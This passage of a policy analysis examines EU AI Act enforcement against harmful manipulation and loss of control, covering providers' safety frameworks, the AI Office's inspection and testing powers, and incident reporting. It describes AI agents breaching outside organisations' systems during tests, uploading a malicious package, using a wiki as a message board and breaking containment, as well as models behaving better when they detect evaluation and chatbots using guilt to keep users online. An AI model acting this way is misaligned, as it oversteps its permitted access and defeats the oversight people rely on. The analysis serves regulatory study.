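| 3 million full conversations | 387,000 | 139,000 to 163,000 | 57,000 |
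| 150,000 full conversations | 19,400 | 7,000 to 8,100 | 2,900 |

The estimates range from 2,900 to 387,000, and they depend more on the share of people who agree to talk than on any plausible difference between two leading models. They also depend on people's starting opinions. In a bitter referendum where only 3% of people begin just below the midpoint, three million conversations would at first switch 90,000 people, less than a quarter of the original figure. A provider that reports a single number should therefore state its assumptions about reach, starting opinions and time.

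Even a figure of 387,000 people would not be evidence of harm in law. Some of them may have sensibly changed their minds after hearing accurate information, and Article 5 allows that kind of persuasion. An authority would still have to show that a manipulative technique had impaired people's decisions and made significant harm reasonably likely. Under the Code, the figure would help to show that a large population was at risk, but the provider would also have to ask whether the model had distorted people's beliefs or merely changed them.

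It would help with that question if the researchers also asked participants when the polling stations close. Suppose the share who wrongly answered six o'clock was four percentage points higher after talking to the AI than in the control group. In 150,000 conversations, the campaign would have misled about 6,000 people in a way that could make them miss their chance to vote. This would be a much better reason to act than the figure of 387,000, even though the number is much smaller. The researchers would have to correct the mistake before participants left.

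### How leading providers treat manipulation

In the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main dangers, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

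The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had disappeared even from the list of risks OpenAI was still researching. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the earlier version. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. An anonymous AI safety researcher told the magazine that the change seemed reasonable. He thought terms of service could deal with manipulation because it is vaguer than a risk such as biological weapons and hard to test before release.

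OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a separate document for complying with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. The document has three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and argues that monitoring models after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing them beforehand.

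Anthropic also makes this division. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not for manipulation. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, does include manipulation. Regulation seems to be a large part of why both companies address this risk.

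Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its main safety framework in September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google, too, calls this exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because it expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

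| Provider | Main safety policy | Document for legal compliance | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion in 2025 | Covers manipulation | None published |
| Anthropic | No threshold for manipulation | Covers manipulation | Only in the compliance framework, if at all |
| Google | Covers manipulation | Not separate for this risk | Described in words, without a number |

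OpenAI's public summary doesn't appear to contain the measurable tiers that the Code requires for manipulation, although the full version that the AI Office receives may contain more. Google's threshold is more specific, but "substantially" could mean 5 points or 25. Hackenburg's results suggest a better threshold, such as a specified lead over trained human persuaders combined with a maximum share of false claims.

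OpenAI is right that monitoring can find things that a test can't, especially a network of fake accounts run by one campaign. But monitoring starts only after the model is released, and it is much less useful when customers run the model on their own computers or when each conversation looks like an ordinary chat about politics. The claim that manipulation is too hard to test before release is less convincing now than it was in April 2025, because researchers have since run persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of people, and Google has used such experiments to assess Gemini 3 Pro. A provider that still prefers to wait for evidence from real users should have to explain to the AI Office why it can't run even a small experiment first.

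## What the Commission can inspect and test itself

The AI Office can check a provider's claim that it can't test for manipulation before release. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand the provider's records, test the model itself, order safeguards and fine the company. But only about 40 people work in the unit that examines the most advanced models, so the Office can use its strongest powers on just a few models a year.

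| Power | What triggers it | What it gives the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the Scientific Panel (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | A reasoned warning |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need to check compliance | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Access to the model |
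| Measures (Article 93) | Necessity, and for safeguards against systemic risk, serious concern after an evaluation | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Requests for information and alerts

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must draw up under the AI Act, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The first requests went to over 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

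A request for records can reveal a serious mistake without anyone running a test. Fjordmark, the invented provider, released its office model F3 after new safeguards cut the rate at which F3 kept its access to six in 200 tests, or 3%. Adding the safety margin of five percentage points gave 8%, below the company's limit of 10%. Suppose the AI Office asks for all 200 records and finds that the simulated office crashed in 90 tests, and that Fjordmark counted each crash as F3 losing its access. Without the crashed tests, the rate is six in 110, or 5.5%. Adding the margin gives 10.5%, which is above the limit, so Fjordmark should not have released the model.

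This works only if the records exist and the Office knows to ask for them. A company that never tested for emotional pressure on lonely users has no results to hand over, though its answer would at least show that it hadn't tested.

The Scientific Panel can use an alert under Article 90 to draw attention to a model that the Office isn't watching. It must give the facts and its reasons, and it may include information it gathered on its own initiative. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may choose to use its other powers. It can also act without an alert.

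### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the Office has too little information to assess compliance or wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must consult the AI Board first but doesn't need the Board's permission. It may begin with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards.

The Act mentions access through an API (an interface through which software can use the model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. The Commission may request:

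- the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). They also allow the Commission to set minimum technical requirements, such as for speed. Without such a requirement, a provider could grant access so slow that a test of 10,000 office jobs would take months.

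The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could see the test questions and train its next model on them. The model could still recognise a test, but the power to change the system's state may help evaluators address this. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3 took more covert actions when they reduced its awareness of being tested. With sufficiently deep access, the AI Office could try the same experiment on a model that had seemed perfectly behaved.

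The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. It may choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, select from a standing list or use ordinary procurement. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared staff, management or resources. The people best able to test these models have often worked with the companies that make them. For example, Anthropic gives some METR staff company hardware and office space, which would be relevant if the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an Anthropic model. Such ties don't automatically exclude an expert, and the Commission decides how much weight to give them.

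It is much less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that an unreleased model falls outside Article 92, even if hundreds of its employees rely on it every day.

### Orders, fines and procedure

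Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. It can ask for safeguards if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first of these provisions does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. If Fjordmark's assessment is poor, the Commission can fine the company but cannot use this provision to order a better assessment. Under the second provision, the Commission must evaluate the model before it can require safeguards. Even documents that show serious problems are not enough, so the Commission's ability to run or commission credible tests affects what it can order.

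Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for taking a model off the market, beyond the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still demand strong evidence for such a drastic step.

A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. Fjordmark might promise to supply F3 only to customers whose logins expire after 15 minutes. The Commission can make that promise binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If Fjordmark breaks the promise, the Commission can reopen the case.

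The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, but the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. This power could be very useful if an agent were spreading through customers' systems. But a provider could challenge it by arguing that a power to stop sales needs a clearer basis in the Act, which only authorised the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines.

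Article 101 limits fines to 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, which does not match Article 101. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

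A single fine may not be enough to make a company open its systems. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies, but doesn't clearly authorise the Commission to impose them on model providers.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. A small number of the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see more of the file.

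If the Commission's case depends on a secret test, these rights will probably require it to reveal enough for the provider to challenge the result. The provider could then prepare its next model for similar tasks, so the Commission may have to replace the test after using it to prove a breach.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or another investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can therefore return to an old risk assessment after learning how the model behaved in practice.

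### Wider powers over chatbots and other AI systems

Since the 2026 amendments, Article 75 has made the AI Office solely responsible for many systems that run on their provider's own model. The Office is also responsible for pre-market checks of the high-risk systems that need third-party approval, although independent testing bodies will carry out the checks.

Article 75a gives the Office powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. If someone obstructs them, they can call on national authorities and, if necessary, the police. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must get it. The Office can also order a company to keep data that might otherwise be lost.

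The Office also has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which include acquiring products under a false identity. If a model provider runs its own companion chatbot, inspectors could open 50 accounts as ordinary users without the company's knowledge, say goodnight every evening for a month, and count the replies that use guilt to keep them online. They could then order the company to preserve the results of any experiment in which it compared farewell messages.

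*Article 75c* also allows periodic penalty payments for these systems, and the Office can recover its costs when it finds a breach. The rules on evaluating models contain no right to recover costs.

The inspection power is less helpful for loss of control. It covers premises in the EU, while much of the relevant work takes place in California. The Office can inspect remotely, but the inspection has to concern an AI system, so the Office cannot use a chatbot as a pretext for searching a research laboratory. If it lawfully finds evidence about the underlying model, it can probably use that evidence, because Article 75a requires only that the information be used for the purposes of the AI Act.

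### Staff, advisers and tip-offs

Reports of the Office's staff numbers differ mainly because they count different groups. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, which is almost certainly the same unit. Neither article explains the difference between 36 and over 40, which might come from staff turnover or from who counts as staff.

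Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71. That leaves roughly 30 to 35 people for regulation and compliance. The rest of the Office works on other subjects such as AI research and health. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units in 2027.

If there are ten providers, in line with what the Code's drafters expected, and four mandatory risks, 40 people amount to one person per risk at each company. That person might have to handle several new models a year. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In its summary of the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament notes that the Commission must give the Office adequate staff, money and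 technical resources, but gives no number.

The AI Office has been slow to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office had attracted some excellent researchers but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate as adviser. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. His field is much closer to loss of control than to manipulation. For manipulation, the Office also needs people who can run psychology experiments.

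Outsiders can help the Office decide where to look. As the European Commission announced in August, it has opened three channels:

- anyone can complain about a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises
- people who work with providers of systems or models can securely report possible violations
- companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider

The whistleblower channel could help the Office more than several extra inspectors would. For example, an employee who knows that the safety team repeated a test until it got a good score can tell the Office the test's name and date. The Office can then request the record of that test, and the provider risks a fine if it leaves anything out. Ordinary users have no dedicated channel for concerns about a model, but they can complain about a chatbot if the Office supervises it.

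### Buying tests from contractors

The Commission can also pay others to develop methods that its staff lack. In 2025 it published a call for tenders worth €9.08 million for technical assistance on AI safety. The six lots covered loss of control, harmful manipulation, weapons, cyber offence, wider effects on society, and software for testing models as agents.

For each risk, contractors must organise workshops to work out how harm could occur, build evaluation tools, and monitor how the risk develops. They must also write a reference procedure for assessing the risk and a template for reporting the results. The template may prove one of the most useful products, because the Office could compare companies far more easily if every provider had to report the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and the share of tests it recognised as tests.

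METR, which has a contract with the Commission, has more experience testing for loss of control than the Office could quickly build itself. However, the Commission should be careful about asking METR to judge Anthropic's compliance.

The budget averages about €1.5 million per lot. Suppose a test collection has 50 long tasks, each of which would take a person 40 hours. Timing three professionals on every task would take 6,000 hours and cost €600,000 at €100 an hour, not including pay for the people who design the tasks. The budget is enough for a useful set of tests, but not for replacing them every time models improve.

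### What the Joint Research Centre's studies propose

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned six studies from outside experts to help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The studies don't represent the Commission's position. Three of them deal with safety tests, general capabilities and the number of people a model reaches.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes testing in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first undergo fairly cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in conversations with simulated users. Models that scored above a threshold, showed a warning sign or were intended for a high-risk field would then undergo more expensive tests for specific risks. A group of experts would set the threshold, and Vanschoren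 suggests updating the tests about every six months.

This would suit an office with limited staff, but the quick checks would have to be reliable enough to justify exempting a model from further testing. A model could pass by recognising the simulation and behaving well. The first tier should therefore include at least some tests of what a model can do under instruction, since good behaviour in a short conversation provides little protection if the model can easily do harm when asked.

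Vanschoren thinks tests for both risks are at an early stage, and the examples support this. The examples for manipulation include TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to get money from another. Neither measures the effect on a person. The main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which does not measure whether a model would obey an instruction to stop.

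Another study in the collection, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, concerns general ability. It uses *principal component analysis*, a way of condensing many test scores into a few numbers. The analyst first puts all the scores on a common scale, so that an easy test and a hard one are comparable. A model's combined score is then:

combined score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

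Each z is the model's scaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. The weights are the ones that make the combined scores vary as much as possible between models, with their squares summing to 1. Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at programming and science, so a single number can often capture most of the differences between them.

The method requires little new testing because it can use existing results, and a provider gains little by training its model for one particular test. But a single number can fail to reflect an unusual skill. Mathematics scores, for example, would not have predicted that Hackenburg and colleagues could make a small model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Principal components are therefore better for deciding which models are among the most advanced than for finding dangerous exceptions.

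*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk* looks at how widely people use a model. Reach matters a lot for manipulation, since a small effect on 20 million users may be worse than a large one on 2,000. Reach is a poor guide to the risk that a company loses control of a model it has not yet released. It is also hard to measure for models that anyone can download and run privately.

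A later study for the Commission, from October 2026, covers who is responsible for risk inside a company. Better tests for loss of control and manipulation are still needed.

### Which methods the AI Office can afford

The costs below are rough estimates based on €500 per working day for each staff member or hired specialist. They exclude computing, which could be expensive for tests of long tasks.

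| Method | Access needed | People and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Provider's report and test records | 3 people with technical and legal skills, 3 weeks | €22,500 |
| Rerunning a provider's tests | The model, test code and settings | 2 engineers, 4 weeks | €20,000 |
| Running private tests | The model, with logging switched off | Test designers for several months, then 2 engineers for 2 weeks per model | €600,000 or more to build, €10,000 per model |
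| Experiments with people | The model and several thousand participants | 2 behavioural scientists, 3 months | €75,000 |
| Deep or on-site access | Weights, internal tools, records and staff | 5 specialists, 3 months | €150,000 |
| Analysing an incident | Logs and the provider's account | 1 analyst, 2 weeks | €5,000 |

The methods also differ in what they can establish about each risk.

| Method | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
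|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Whether the provider's evidence supports its conclusion | The same, and whether it tested more than political persuasion |
| Rerunning a provider's tests | Whether the reported scores are right | Whether the model uses manipulative techniques as often as reported |
| Running private tests | Whether the provider missed an ability or a kind of misbehaviour | How the model treats users in situations it has not trained on |
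| Experiments with people | Whether overseers notice a problem and stop an agent in time | The average effect on beliefs and choices, short of serious harm |
| Deep or on-site access | Whether the model recognises tests, and whether monitoring and shutdown work | What the company's own experiments on users found |
| Analysing an incident | That a failure can happen, and why | That someone suffered harm, though often not what caused it |

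Reviewing documents is the best place to start because it takes few resources, covers every risk and can show which tests are worth repeating. However, it depends more than any other method on the provider's honesty. Rerunning the provider's tests partly corrects for this, but if the provider's simulated workplace was unrealistic, the Office will get the same unrealistic result.

Private tests address that weakness for loss of control. For manipulation, they need to be combined with experiments on people, because a transcript doesn't show whether a technique worked. An experiment costs little compared with a company's turnover or even the Office's budget. The main obstacles are ethical approval, the time an experiment takes, and the need to repeat it in several languages.

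Of the listed methods, only deep access could seriously test whether a model behaves well because it detects that it is being observed. Even with deep access, five specialists working for three months might miss a problem that the company's own researchers had also missed for a year. Deep access might produce results more quickly for manipulation, since the company may already have compared two versions of its chatbot on 200,000 users. An inspector who finds those results could learn more from them than from a new experiment with 3,200 paid participants.

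Forty people working 220 days a year provide 8,800 working days. Suppose ten providers each submit four model reports a year. Each year, the AI Office could then:

- review all 40 reports (1,800 days)
- rerun tests on ten models (400 days)
- run its existing private tests on ten models (200 days)
- conduct ten experiments with people (1,200 days)
- examine three models with deep access (900 days)

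The total is 4,500 days, about half of what the unit has. The other half would have to cover incidents, correspondence with providers, management, court cases, and testing for cyber offence and weapons. The programme is demanding but feasible if the Office can find enough people with the right skills. Deep access to all 40 models would take 12,000 days, more than the whole unit has.

### How much still depends on providers' own declarations

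One objection to this system is that companies assess themselves, from writing the risk tiers to deciding whether the result is acceptable. Most of the information the AI Office receives comes from the company it is examining.

The European Commission replies that it has been questioning providers about their methods in technical compliance dialogues since 2025. It calls these its "first tool of choice" and plans to continue or intensify them, and it can use its new powers if they fail. Starting with dialogue is reasonable, because an engineer may explain a confusing test in an hour, whereas a formal request could take weeks. But a dialogue relies on the company's account. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

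Self-declaration is less of a problem when a regulator can check it against other sources. Tax authorities, for example, rely on people to declare their income but can compare a return with records from employers and banks. The AI Office has fewer sources of this kind. It could make better use of those it has by comparing each model report with customers' complaints, incident reports and tips from employees. When these conflict with the report, the Office has a specific reason to ask for the underlying records or evaluate the model.

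Providers should also expect some checks when nothing appears to be wrong. Article 92 probably allows this for models with systemic risk, since the Office may evaluate them to investigate such risks without an alert or a suspected breach. The Office could pick ten of the 40 reports at random each year and rerun one important test from each. Any given Fjordmark report would then have a one in four chance of being checked, which would give the company a much stronger reason to look for problems like the 90 crashes of its simulated office.

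## Incident reports and the first enforcement case

Random checks may find a problem before it hurts anyone. Once something has gone seriously wrong, a provider of a model with systemic risk must tell the AI Office without being asked. This duty became important in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests. The Commission's response is its first real attempt to enforce the rules on systemic risk, but the companies may have a good argument that those rules don't apply to tests.

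### What providers must report, and how quickly

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 55(1)(c), model providers must report such incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets specific deadlines.

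| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying or theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

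The deadline for a report runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. If an agent breaks into a company on 10 May and its provider discovers this on 1 July, the report is due on 6 July. A provider that doesn't look for incidents might never face a deadline, so the Code also requires signatories to check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and users to report problems. A provider must report an incident even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm.

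The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the provider is doing about it. The root cause analysis can come later, in updates every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In loss-of-control incidents, the AI Office usually most needs to know the cause, because it determines whether other products built on the same model are at risk.

A model that copies itself out of its developer's secure storage falls into the five-day category, as does the theft of a model by a human hacker. Both count as "(self-)exfiltration" under the Code, a term that covers access to the weights as well as their transfer. The category applies even if the copy has harmed nobody, which is sensible because such a copy would be hard to shut down.

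However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in that did little damage was not a serious incident. The Commission would probably reply that the provider accepted the five-day deadline when it signed the Code. That is a good reply to a signatory, but it wouldn't work against Meta, which hasn't signed.

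Providers don't have to separately report a *near miss*, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. They must still update their model report if the near miss seriously undermines the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The same applies to serious incidents and near misses involving a competitor's model with similar capabilities. An inspector could therefore ask every provider what it changed in its assessment after the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic became public.

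### Would manipulation ever appear in an incident report?

The most extreme cases should lead to incident reports. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the provider must report the death within ten days of first suspecting a connection. Providers must also report serious harm to someone's mental health.

Providers would probably never report most manipulation to the AI Office, because the reporting deadlines assume that the provider learns of a harmful event at some point. The divorced man with the companion app lost sleep and friends over five months, and he may blame his divorce for both. The app's maker has the chat logs but no duty under Article 55, and the model's provider may never see the logs.

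Political manipulation is even less likely to appear in incident reports. Someone who changed their mind after talking to a chatbot has no reason to complain, and a changed belief isn't one of the four harms. If a provider finds a network of fake accounts trying to influence a referendum, it may close the accounts and publish a report on misuse without calling this a serious incident.

A provider's own experiments might reveal more. In the hypothetical comparison of 200,000 users, the farewell messages had probably caused about 200 cases of severe sleep problems. If a model provider found this in its own chatbot, the AI Office could argue that the result started the 15-day reporting period, since the Code covers indirect harm and reasonable suspicion. The provider would answer that a statistical difference is not an incident. The Office's reading would make the reporting duty far more useful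 in cases of manipulation, but the Code's text does not clearly support it.

### The break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to between May and July.

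Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Six days later, researchers published evidence that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the programming language Ruby.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

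Anthropic's explanation therefore combines a human mistake, connecting the test to the real internet, with a fault in the models. An outside assessment of the OpenAI case reached a similar conclusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises a brief by 40 experts convened by the UN General Assembly. The panel's default interpretation is that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

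These two explanations call for different remedies. Better isolation of test environments would fix the first problem within weeks. If the second is also real, isolation would only delay further incidents, because the same model would behave badly wherever customers gave it enough access. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control from this one case, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that agents will remain controllable.

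### How the Commission responded

The Commission had already sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, under the title "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler considers misleading. One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and transparency. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests mainly went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Most of the recipients probably had no model with systemic risk, since few companies build models that advanced.

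On 7 September the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki in Graz, but would not say when. The date matters because, according to The Next Web, which Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leadership had known about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any of the Code's deadlines. Agents leaving messages on a wiki may not amount to a serious incident under the Act, so OpenAI may have reported more than it had to.

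On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could even recall models.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins came in October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, appeared on 9 October. That day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, addressed a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor the newest models, and AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen described requests to providers worldwide that offer the most advanced models. One question was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of.

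Five days later, in Dublin, Virkkunen said the topics were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did, and it called the cases an investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office had therefore tried dialogue first, as it had promised, and moved beyond it within about two months of getting its powers.

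In November the Commission asked for more. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* sets out the questions, some of which came from the panel's members:

- in which instances did models breach containment (all of them, not only the ones already public)?
- was the EU affected?
- what have the companies changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices?

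The first question goes further than Commitment 9 because it also covers escapes that did no serious harm. The last question is the most useful for judging compliance with Article 55. If a company says it did not change its risk assessment after its agents hacked outsiders, the AI Office has a strong case that the assessment is out of date. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

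On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

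In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step available, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market. They also call for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

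The letter also demands that the EU be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the use of computing power, which seems more urgent. The signatories note that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A fine for these break-ins might deter others, but it wouldn't help the AI Office find out whether more had happened.

### Does the AI Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

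Lawyers whom Euronews consulted in October doubted that the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. Three provisions are relevant.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion is a weak defence for OpenAI or Anthropic, which develop models mainly to sell access to them.

Article 2(8) is much better for them because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release from the Act. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test counts as real-world testing once the agent reaches a real company. But an accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, with the aim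 of gathering data.

Article 3(63) also supports the companies, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes research models and prototypes before their release. If an unreleased model isn't a general-purpose AI model, it can't be one with systemic risk, so Article 55 doesn't apply to it. This is the companies' strongest argument because it rests on the wording of the Act's articles, which the Commission can't override with a recital or its own guidelines.

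The Commission's best answer is Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess systemic risks from the "development" of their models, as well as from their release and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have very little effect. Article 52 also supports the Commission's position, since a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model that is still in training. Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident if the development of its model causes one.

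In its July 2025 guidelines on the obligations of model providers, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and treats the provider's later development work as part of the same model. It also regards a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its chatbot might therefore have placed that model on the market without selling access to it. The guidelines are not binding, and companies could challenge this reading in court.

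Much depends on the status of the model when the test went wrong.

| Status of the model | How good a defence is the research exemption? |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Poor, because Articles 2(8) and 3(63) concern only the period before release |
| A further-trained version of a model on the EU market | Doubtful, because the guidelines treat both as the same model |
| Unreleased at the time, released later | Good for the test itself, poor for a risk assessment that ignored what happened |
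| Never released | Strong, unless the company relied on the model for its products |

According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of the two companies' models were available in the EU. The Commission will have to establish this for each incident before it can rely on the first two rows.

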